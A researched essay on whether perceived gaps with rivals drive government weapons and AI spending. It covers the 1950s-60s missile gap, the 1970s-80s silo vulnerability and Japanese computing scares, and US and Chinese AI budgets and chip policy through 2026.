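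In November 1959 the Air Force's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by mid-1962, 385 of them on launchers, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, reports that the Soviet Union turned out to have 38 launchers. According to the news site Minval, a recent *Foreign Policy* article comparing the AI race with the missile gap reports instead that the Air Force expected 500 missiles by 1960.

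Officials treated the gap as a window of vulnerability. A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian called it "a crucial question" whether Soviet leaders would think they could gain an advantage in 1961 by deploying ICBMs quickly. American missiles in protected underground sites would not be ready until later.

The armed services disagreed about how many Soviet missiles to expect. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists what each service had forecast in 1960. The table compares those forecasts with Parkinson and Potter's figures for the actual number of launchers.

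| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The Air Force, which would get most of the money for new long-range missiles, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which might lose money to it, gave the lowest. The Air Force's estimate for mid-1963 was 609 launchers too high and the other two services' was 109 too high, so they did not share about four-fifths of the Air Force's error. Rivalry between the services helps explain why their estimates differed, but not why even the Army and Navy expected 12 times as many launchers for mid-1961 as there were.

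American analysts had all seen the Soviet Union testing the SS-6 missile, and most assumed that it would deploy many of them. The missile was huge, and its fuel couldn't stay in it for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better design. The analysts didn't know about that decision. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged their mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

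By April 1960 a working group had checked about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to miss. The Air Force thought the evidence existed and the searchers had failed to find it. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that was on its way to photograph more of the suspected sites.

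Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer who spied for the CIA and Britain largely settled the argument. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force disagreed and forecast 250.

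### What the missile gap added to the budget

Four months after Sputnik, the U.S. Air Force said in its memo *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) that it wanted 600 ICBMs by the 1964 fiscal year, the same number as the Gaither committee. Of these, 200 would be older Atlas and Titan missiles and 400 would be Minuteman, a new, cheaper missile. The yearly costs add up to about $7.5 billion over seven years.

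The Air Force needed about $2.5 billion for the first two years and already had $2.1 billion. Most of the remaining $0.4 billion or so was for Minuteman, which had no funding yet, so the Air Force would probably have built many Atlas and Titan missiles without the scare. But the government may have provided some of the $2.1 billion in response to Sputnik, so the scare could account for more than the $0.4 billion shortfall.

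John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, found no evidence of a large Soviet ICBM force. The Minuteman force still grew, reaching 1,000 missiles in 1967, two and a half times the number in the Air Force's 1958 plan. Fear of a Soviet lead helped to start Minuteman but can't fully explain the force's size, because McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles several years after the September 1961 estimate.

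The United States kept building partly because the Soviet Union might still catch up. Even in September 1961, analysts thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. Domestic politics probably mattered too, because Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap and would have found it awkward to cut missiles. Lyndon Johnson had led a hostile hearing on the gap as a senator in 1960. As president in 1967, he said satellite photographs had shown that the old guesses were far off, and he admitted that the United States had been building things it didn't need.

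### How the build-up looked from Moscow

In 1961 the Soviet Union had a handful of ICBMs, while the United States planned to have hundreds. Khrushchev's boasts had made his country look stronger than it was, but they also helped persuade Americans to build a missile force far larger than his. The Soviet Union had many medium-range missiles, but they couldn't reach most of the United States from Soviet territory. Putting some of them in Cuba in 1962 was a quick way to threaten American cities, and historians often count this among Khrushchev's motives.

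In March 1963 American analysts judged Soviet leaders "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). They expected the Soviet Union to make up for its smaller force in other ways, such as missile defences, rather than try to match American numbers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, and its build-up helped set off the American debate over missile vulnerability later that decade.

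The Soviet build-up came after the American one, which is consistent with Moscow reacting to it. But the Soviet Union had started its first ICBM sites before the end of 1961, when the Minuteman force did not yet exist. It then started no new sites for a while. Late in 1963, American analysts attributed this pause mainly to technical problems and thought Soviet planners had made important new decisions about their missiles in 1962, according to another estimate from the Office of the Historian. Moscow probably wanted a large force all along, and the American build-up may have made it want a larger one.

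### Why do governments build weapons?

One explanation for arms programmes is action and reaction, in which each side builds because the other has built or seems about to. In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), Graham Allison and Frederic Morris gave more weight to causes inside each country. Armed services want particular weapons, while laboratories and companies want work, and politicians bargain over the result. Developing a weapon also takes years, so a programme may begin long before the threat that officials later use to justify it.

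The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours nuclear modernisation, argues that since the 1960s the United States has been reacting to its opponents' weapons and aggressive foreign policies, and that American weapons do not drive the arms race. This is still an action-reaction account, but with the other side acting first. It fits the missile gap poorly, because in 1961 the United States was reacting partly to missiles that didn't exist.

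In these cases, governments seem to have been readier to start programmes when a rival looked strong than to stop them when it looked weak. Britain built its four extra dreadnoughts after correcting the forecast. The United States finished the atomic bomb after learning that Germany didn't have one, and it expanded the Minuteman force after finding that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs. If governments had only been reacting to their rivals, good news should have cut spending about as readily as bad news raised it.

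This pattern supports Allison and Morris, since the navy, the Air Force and their contractors still wanted the weapons after the threat had shrunk. But some of it could be sensible policy. Finishing a half-built weapon is cheaper than starting a new one, and the government may have found another use for it. The rival's weakness may also be temporary. Germany went to war with Britain five years after the dreadnought scare, and the Soviet Union eventually built a large missile force.

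To separate these possibilities, Charles Glaser asks in *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000) and *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) whether building weapons was a government's best choice given what it could reasonably know at the time. If it was, the arms race is mostly a symptom of a dangerous situation. If it wasn't, perhaps because a military service or an industry had too much influence, the weapons themselves can make the country less safe.

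By that standard, the early American work on the bomb looks reasonable, since a German bomb would have been catastrophic and nobody could rule it out. Britain's decision in March 1909 to take the power to build four extra dreadnoughts was defensible too, because Germany really had placed contracts early and Tirpitz had previously denied doing such things. The case for the July decision to build them was weaker. Minuteman is harder to judge, since 1,000 missiles were far more than the Soviet force of 1961 could justify but fewer than the Soviet Union had a decade later.

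### Gaps that were real

People remember the dreadnought scare and the missile gap partly because the forecasts were so wrong. Correct warnings rarely become famous, so a list of famous scares makes governments look worse at judging their rivals than they are.

The intelligence estimate that ended the belief in an intercontinental missile gap also confirmed that Western Europe faced a large Soviet medium-range missile force it couldn't match. It put that force at about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. American analysts had given almost the same figure in June 1961, but they now had better evidence for it.

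The United States placed medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey, but it never tried to match the Soviet number and withdrew them by the end of 1963. The real gap in medium-range missiles therefore seems to have led to a smaller American missile programme than the imaginary gap in long-range missiles did. American bombers and long-range missiles could already strike the same Soviet targets, which reduced the need for more missiles in Europe. Missiles aimed at Europe may also have worried American voters less than missiles aimed at the United States.

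Governments also underestimate their rivals. According to Houghton, American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the first one came almost four years sooner, in 1949. An underestimate doesn't cause a scare in advance, so it isn't counted among the false alarms, but it can still be very expensive because the government has to spend in a hurry afterwards.

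The 1958 estimate that gave the figure of 500 ICBMs also contained better forecasts. It forecast that the Soviet Union could hit the moon with a rocket by 1959, which it did, and could put a person in orbit by 1960. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961.

A fair test of whether governments perceive gaps accurately would start with every estimate an intelligence service made over some period, not just the famous ones. Researchers would compare each estimate with what the rival turned out to have, then check whether spending changed after the estimate rose or fell. American estimates of Soviet forces would be a good first set to study, because the government has declassified many of them and they often record which agency disagreed.

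## The missile vulnerability and Japanese computing scares, 1976 to 1993

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had the large missile force that Americans had wrongly feared in 1960. Some American experts warned that it could destroy US missiles in their silos, and their warnings made the phrase "window of vulnerability" famous. The Soviet missiles were less accurate than Americans thought. A few years later Japan announced a plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States started a billion-dollar AI programme partly in response, when the Japanese computers were still only a plan.

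### Two warheads for every silo

About 1,000 American Minuteman missiles stood in underground silos. Only a very close nuclear explosion could destroy one, so an attacker needed many accurate warheads. In 1974 the Soviet Union deployed its first missile that could send several warheads to separate targets. Podvig (2008) reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year.

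If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying its target, a silo has a 9% chance of surviving both (0.3 × 0.3). About 90 silos would be left. In 1981, US intelligence agencies forecast nearly the same result, saying that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy about 90% of US silos by the mid-1980s. If each Soviet missile carried ten warheads, the attack would take only 200 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles.

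The calculation assumes that the two warheads fail independently. If both miss for the same reason, such as a guidance error that nobody found in testing, the second adds little, and in the extreme case 300 silos survive.

It also leaves out the submarines and bombers that carried many of America's nuclear weapons. By a 1980 American estimate, these could still destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value.

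People who feared the window replied that only land-based missiles were accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so a president who lost them could do little except attack cities. The Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American cities. A president who foresaw this might not retaliate at all, and Soviet leaders, knowing this, might push harder in a crisis without firing anything. But to actually attack, they would have had to risk their country on the assumption that an American president would do nothing after they fired some 2,000 nuclear warheads at the United States.

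### Team B and the accuracy of Soviet missiles

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, review the agency's evidence on Soviet forces. One panel studied missile accuracy. The best-known, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Paul Nitze, who advised Team B, also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger. This lobbying group started in 1976 and took its name from one that had campaigned for the military build-up of 1950. Nitze had helped write the policy paper behind that build-up. Ronald Reagan joined the new committee in 1979, and 33 of its other members later served in his administration.

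Podvig compares American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet records that became available after the Cold War. Each figure in the table is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First multiple-warhead missiles, before Team B | 470 metres | 650–700 metres |
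| The same missiles, after Team B | 400 metres | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The CIA had already overestimated Soviet missiles, and Team B's criticism moved its estimate further from the truth. Podvig says this change made little difference by itself. A bigger mistake followed when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the new missiles they had been expecting in the 1980s, and assumed they would be as accurate.

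A standard formula shows why accuracy mattered so much. If half the warheads land within a distance *C* of the target, and an explosion destroys a silo within a distance *R*, each warhead's chance of destroying the silo is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²).

Suppose that chance is 70% when *C* is 250 metres, the middle of the American estimate for the improved missiles. If *C* is instead 400 metres, about what Soviet tests showed, the chance falls to 38%. An attack with two warheads per silo would then leave about 390 silos instead of 90. In a fuller calculation using the actual mix of Soviet missiles and warheads, Podvig finds that in 1991 the Soviet Union only just reached the ability American analysts had credited it with in 1981.

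American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought the silos could withstand pressures of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and about 40% could withstand no more than 150. By 1979 Soviet land-based missiles were more exposed than American ones, and an American attack would have left only about 300 of the 1,400 to retaliate.

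Pipes later argued that Team B had been asked about Soviet strategy and had been right about it. The political scientist Richard Betts thinks the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Soviet officers planned to fight aggressively if war came, but there was much evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

The records support Betts's distinction. Soviet engineers worked hard on missiles that could still launch after a nuclear attack and on mobile missiles that would be hard to find. They also developed a guided warhead that would have been much more accurate, but the government didn't deploy it. Podvig thinks a government planning a first strike would hardly have made that choice. He attributes the build-up mainly to the momentum of the Soviet arms industry.

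### A new missile in the old silos

Supporters of a build-up wanted a land-based missile that could survive a Soviet attack and then destroy the remaining Soviet silos. The Pentagon's answer was the MX. Supporters expected the window to stay open until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* reports that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, expected five to seven dangerous years, and that no Soviet authority supported the idea of a window.

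One plan was to move each MX missile among many shelters so that Soviet planners wouldn't know which one held it. With 20 shelters per missile, an attacker would need 40 warheads to be as sure of destroying it as they would be with two warheads against an ordinary silo. But the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads, and the United States would then need more shelters.

The Reagan administration dropped the shelters. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main argument for a new missile. The government gave up on basing the MX where it could survive a Soviet attack, but the missile could still serve its other purpose of threatening Soviet silos.

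In 1985, with better intelligence, American analysts revised their accuracy figure for the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, from about 220 metres to about 390. By then, work on the MX and on Trident II, a new submarine missile, was well under way.

The new missiles may also have looked threatening from Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet commanders saw in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected. They concluded that the missiles inside were for a first strike, since they seemed unlikely to survive one. The vulnerability that worried Americans therefore looked to Soviet officers like evidence of aggressive plans, and putting more powerful missiles in the same silos was unlikely to reassure them.

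Podvig thinks the American build-up was largely a reaction to the Soviet missile programme, but other events also pushed the defence budget up. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the AI programme that began in these years, note that inflation-adjusted defence spending in 1977 was the lowest since 1951. It began to rise in earnest after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Before leaving office, President Carter proposed an increase of $26.4 billion for 1982, and Reagan asked for another $32.6 billion.

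Those increases also paid for ships, aircraft and salaries, so the window cannot explain all $59 billion. The MX is more clearly a result of the window, since its design and purpose came directly from the argument about silos.

A newly named programme may contain little new money. When Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, got its own office, officials gathered $1.6 billion of existing research from around the government and added $400 million, for a total of $2 billion. Counting the whole $2 billion as a response to a new threat would overstate the increase fivefold.

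### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan unveiled its Fifth Generation project in autumn 1981 and began work in 1982. Japan planned to invest heavily in powerful computers and AI, and one goal was machine translation.

Americans had some reason to worry. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, and had already done well in cars and consumer electronics. Many people expected the same to happen in AI. But success with chips was much better evidence that Japan could manufacture computers than that it could build intelligent ones, because chipmakers were improving a product they already knew how to make, and nobody knew how to make an intelligent computer.

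In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI, an American invention. Feigenbaum took the warning to Congress and suggested that part of the answer was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded his work for years.

Britain responded with the Alvey research programme. American companies also acted before the main government programme began. In 1982 the leaders of 18 companies met to plan a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened the next year. Its members invested $300 million over eight years. In 1984 Congress made joint research easier by giving it some protection from antitrust law, and companies had registered more than 173 research partnerships by 1991.

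### How DARPA used the Japanese threat

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a large increase in research funding whatever Japan did. He thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that universities had been short of money since cuts in the 1970s. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was unveiling its project. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

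Kahn's first written plan, in September 1982, asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. In the version he finished in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival, but the three main research areas were the same. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with critical problems in defence and recent advances in technology.

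Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back believing it was far behind the United States and pursuing the wrong approach, but they still used the threat of Japanese competition to promote the programme. Cooper later admitted that in private talks with members of Congress "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the argument. Roland and Shiman think the Japanese threat helped sell the programme in Congress more than anything else did. One senior congressional aide thought DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

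Cooper's use of the warning is a clear case of threat inflation because he didn't believe it, whereas the British admirals of 1909 probably believed theirs. Other people sincerely feared Japan, including Michael Dertouzos, who ran a leading computer laboratory at MIT and pressed company presidents to respond.

Congress approved the programme in December 1983. Kahn would have wanted DARPA to do the research even without the Japanese scare, but the scare probably helps explain why Congress funded it so readily. The money was added to what DARPA already spent on computing, whereas most of the first missile defence budget was not new money. Reagan's military build-up would have made the extra money easier to find.

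### What the billion dollars bought

By DARPA's accounts, Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. That was large for AI research but small for defence, where the increases that Carter and Reagan proposed for 1982 alone came to 59 times as much. Strategic Computing mattered a great deal to AI research because the field then depended mostly on public money, much of it from DARPA, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains.

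The goal was "machine intelligence". Kahn expected better chips to make better computers possible, which would then run better AI. Cooper thought Congress would want something it could picture, so DARPA promised one application to each of three armed services.

| Service | What DARPA promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Army | A robotic vehicle that could scout a target and report back | DARPA cancelled it, but a related research vehicle survived |
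| Air Force | A computer assistant for pilots | It produced some useful parts before DARPA cancelled it |
| Navy | Software to help commanders manage a battle | The Navy got two working systems for planning and analysis |

The Army's vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA expected it to need an expert system, a program that follows rules taken from human specialists, with about 6,500 rules and a speed of 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle also had to recognise what was in its camera images, and researchers never got machine vision to work reliably enough for that.

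In 1984, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, both members of a Defense Science Board panel, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA thought. Brooks had led a landmark software project at IBM, and Everett had helped build America's computerised air defences. Brooks feared that talented young scientists would waste years on problems that nobody could solve yet.

Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA failed because it tried to plan connections between parts that nobody had invented. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, Gwern suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, hurrying probably had limited value. Extra money could pay for more researchers and faster machines, but researchers in 1983 still couldn't have known which ideas would work.

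The programme's work on speech recognition and understanding ordinary language met or exceeded its goals. The programme also helped make computers with many processors practical, although Thinking Machines, the best-known company building them, failed as a hardware maker. Roland and Shiman mention a claim that one logistics program, DART, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the money spent on AI. Nobody had mentioned a war against Iraq when asking for that money.

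Japan's project improved the country's computing research, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Strategic Computing deserves only some of the credit, because the private research partnerships and the American computer industry also contributed, and DARPA's leaders had thought from the start that Japan was on the wrong path.

### When the original reason disappears

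Both programmes continued after losing an important justification. The MX went ahead after the Scowcroft Commission played down the window of vulnerability. In the late 1980s, once it was clear that DARPA's programme would not produce machine intelligence, the agency moved what remained of it into high-performance computing.

The change probably wasted less in computing than it would have in missiles. Researchers who fail to build a robotic scout can use their computers and training for something else, but an MX missile has few other uses. A government that isn't sure whether a rival is ahead therefore risks less by funding general research than by building a weapon for one particular threat, because some of the research will still be useful if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

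That flexibility also makes failure easier to hide. DARPA's 1983 plan had timelines running to 1993, so Congress could have compared the promises with the results. Congress's auditors reported in 1993 that the programme had changed direction, but Congress didn't ask for a full accounting. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then withdrew its funding before they finished. The agency's computing director worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

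## Do perceived gaps move government spending on AI?

When governments ask for money for AI, they often mention a rival. That doesn't prove the rival is the reason. In the 1980s DARPA's director sold a computing programme to Congress by warning about Japan, although he thought Japan was far behind. A perceived gap probably did cause spending if four conditions hold:

- Officials believed in the gap before they decided to spend.
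- They gave it as a reason at the time.
- The money went to the area where they feared falling behind.
- Other explanations fit the timing, size and purpose of the spending less well.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because governments usually have several reasons to spend. An army may order drones because it fears China, because it has watched the war in Ukraine, or for both reasons.

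### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October. That was 44% more than in 2026. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), $58.5 billion would go to AI and the networks that link American forces. Most of this, $46.0 billion, was for an "AI Arsenal" of largely government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, puts the arsenal at $29.5 billion, perhaps because that figure covers fewer parts. The Pentagon also wanted $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones.

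One office's budget makes the growth in drone spending look larger than it is. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and develops drones, received $225.9 million in 2026 and would get $54.6 billion under the 2027 request, about 240 times as much. But other military offices were already buying drones. ExecutiveGov counts all spending on drones and defences against them, and finds that the request was three times the 2026 level, which implies a rise from about $25 billion to about $75 billion. If this spending had grown only as fast as the whole budget, it would have reached about $36 billion, so a general military build-up leaves nearly $40 billion of the request unexplained.

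The Pentagon says it needs the AI Arsenal to "win the AI arms race". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason, which is that separate offices have been wasting money by buying AI chips in small, unconnected batches. This explains why the Pentagon would want to buy its chips together, but not why it would want $46.0 billion worth of computing. Either the military expects to use far more AI itself, or it wants to outdo China, or both. Officials also promise a "permanent strategic advantage", which would justify spending but gives little reason to hurry.

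For drones, the same document cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts". The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, told reporters that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The chapter that justifies the one-time money for AI and drones doesn't name China or any other country. The closest it comes to doing so is in a request for $500 million, less than 1% of the AI total, for projects under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. Officials say those projects will show the pace the department needs to "stay ahead of our adversaries". Officials may say more about China in secret, since the Pentagon has classified the details of another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence".

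### What officials told Congress about China

Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, mentioned China when he discussed the department's technology plans with a Senate panel on 19 May. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying that America had a "six to 12 month lead" and might be able to extend it. He complained that Chinese companies were distilling American models for a fraction of what those models had cost to develop.

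This is an argument about a window of opportunity, but it fits the budget request badly. Michael said the lead had recently grown by a few months, so alarm at a shrinking gap can't explain why the Pentagon wanted so much more money. He also thought the lead depended on chips, power, innovation and capital. Government drones would add little to any of those. The AI Arsenal would add chips, though mainly for the government's own use, and it wouldn't stop anyone from distilling a commercial model.

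When a senator asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons had kept up with the drone programme, Michael pointed to the threat from adversaries and to lessons from Iran. For example, he wanted machines that could hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

Fear of China was connected to drone spending before the 2027 request. The Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific. The belief that American forces there needed more drones probably helps explain why the Pentagon had a drone programme to expand, but recent wars seem to explain the size of the expansion better.

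### What Congress was willing to pay for

The Pentagon wanted Congress to pass $350 billion of its budget through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. The package contained all $46.0 billion for the AI Arsenal and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. Without the package, spending on drones and counter-drone systems would be about $21 billion, less than in 2026.

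By November 2026, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller package might still pass if it dealt with the defence budget shortfall caused by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

The committees offered much less for drones in the regular defence budget, which Congress was also working on. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee's bill had $1 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate committee's bill had $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the group. The Senate figure is at most 12% of the drone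 money in the package. MeriTalk's account of the Senate bill mentions no money for the AI Arsenal.

The senators were far more generous with missiles and bombs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for extra munitions, almost exactly what the Pentagon had wanted for them in the package. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee names China as one of four adversaries but also says that operations in 2026 showed how small American munitions stocks were. Officials can count missiles much more easily than they can show senators what a six-month lead in AI is worth.

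The committees also disliked how the Pentagon asked for the money. The House committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate committee doubted that "one-time infusions of cash" would be enough. So they may have rejected the package even though they agreed about the danger. But a committee that expected America to lose a decisive lead within a year would probably have found more money for AI, even if it disliked the procedure.

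Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also had domestic reasons for urgency. In October he mentioned postponed maintenance and years of underfunding, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* that after the November elections Hegseth called the last weeks of the old Congress "critically important". Democrats were about to take control, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*, so the administration had to hurry whether or not China was catching up.

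### The ban on Anthropic

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because of a dispute over the company's restrictions. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), apparently a republished New York Times article, reports that in mid-July the Air Force told many of its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software in weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told them to disregard the order for the time being.

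The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout. Senior NSA officials argued that fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

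The government banned one of the best American models in a dispute over how it could use the model, which it would hardly have done if it cared most about its lead. Hegseth evidently cared more about control, at least where he thought he could replace the model. An official said the Pentagon had added a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release, so losing Anthropic may not have seemed like much of a setback.

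A perceived gap better explains the NSA's exception. The people who used Mythos thought America would lose something important without it, and they kept access despite the feud. This is good evidence that fear of losing an advantage can override another policy, but weaker evidence that it affects budgets, because the NSA already used the model and Congress didn't have to find new money for it.

### China after AlphaGo

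In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. That October the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for federal research. China's government followed in July 2017 with its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In it, the government called AI a new focus of international competition, admitted that China was behind in original research, and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

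AlphaGo's victories, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called China's "Sputnik moment", seem more likely to have raised AI's priority than to have started China's AI policy. The plan came after the victories, and its writers clearly believed in a gap. But China's government had already made AI one of the fields in its Internet Plus plan of 2015. In May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, Chinese ministries published a three-year plan for AI, which they had probably started work on before the match.

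The 2017 plan is also a poor guide to government spending. It set targets for the size of the AI industry, such as 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030, but did not set a central government budget. A company's sales count towards such a target even if the company receives no government money.

### The fear of losing access to chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. In May 2024 China set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. China had set up the earlier funds in 2014 and 2019, with about 139 billion and 204 billion yuan, so a new one was due in about 2024 even without the restrictions. The third fund may therefore not be a direct response to them, although it looks like one.

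The fund's size is a little more informative. The second fund was 1.47 times as large as the first. If the third had grown by the same factor, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so the 2022 controls might explain about 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) of its actual size. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two earlier funds. It could easily be too low, because the second fund may have been partly a response to American pressure, after the United States cut off the Chinese company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019.

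China could want its own chips because it fears losing access to foreign ones or because it hopes to overtake the United States. These motives lead to different choices when Washington offers to sell it chips. If China mainly wants to overtake the United States, it should buy the best foreign chips while it can and use them to train better models. If it mainly fears being cut off, it should limit its purchases so that its own chipmakers have customers, even if its AI companies progress more slowly for a few years.

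Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips fits a fear of being cut off, while the Chinese army's interest in Nvidia's best chips suggests that it is less willing to wait for domestic ones. The civilian policy is a fairly clear response to a window of vulnerability. China is exposed until it can make enough good chips itself, its leaders have said for years that they want self-reliance, and the fund finances the industry in which China is exposed.

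The AI Plus plan of August 2025 is harder to connect to either motive. It targets adoption of AI agents and devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China's premier announced AI Plus in March 2024, more than a year before the White House published its own AI plan in July 2025. AI Plus resembles the Internet Plus plan of a decade earlier, and a government that wanted a more productive economy would have good reason to adopt it even without an American rival.

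### How much China spends on AI

Researchers connected to a Chinese think tank, the China Finance 40 Forum, estimated in November 2026 that China would spend about $220 billion on AI that year, about a quarter of the roughly $840 billion the United States would spend. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* explains that the Chinese total combines $160 billion in capital spending, on things such as chips and buildings, with $60 billion for training and running models. Capital spending by China's big technology companies alone is about an eighth of that by their American counterparts.

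The smaller fraction leaves out at least $55 billion of China's capital spending that comes from outside its big technology companies, since an eighth of even the entire $840 billion would be $105 billion. It also leaves out the $60 billion for training and running models.

The larger fraction may overstate China's effort. If a cloud company buys chips and an AI company rents them to train a model, the total could include the same chips twice. The estimate also appeared soon after the Communist Party's newspaper called for more public confidence in Chinese AI, so a narrower gap was welcome in Beijing.

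Both fractions mix public and private money, so neither measures how much the government spends. The totals also don't distinguish a Chinese AI company that buys chips with a state loan from one that uses its own profits. The chip funds are more useful than the $220 billion for judging whether Beijing reacts to perceived gaps.

### Countries that fear their suppliers

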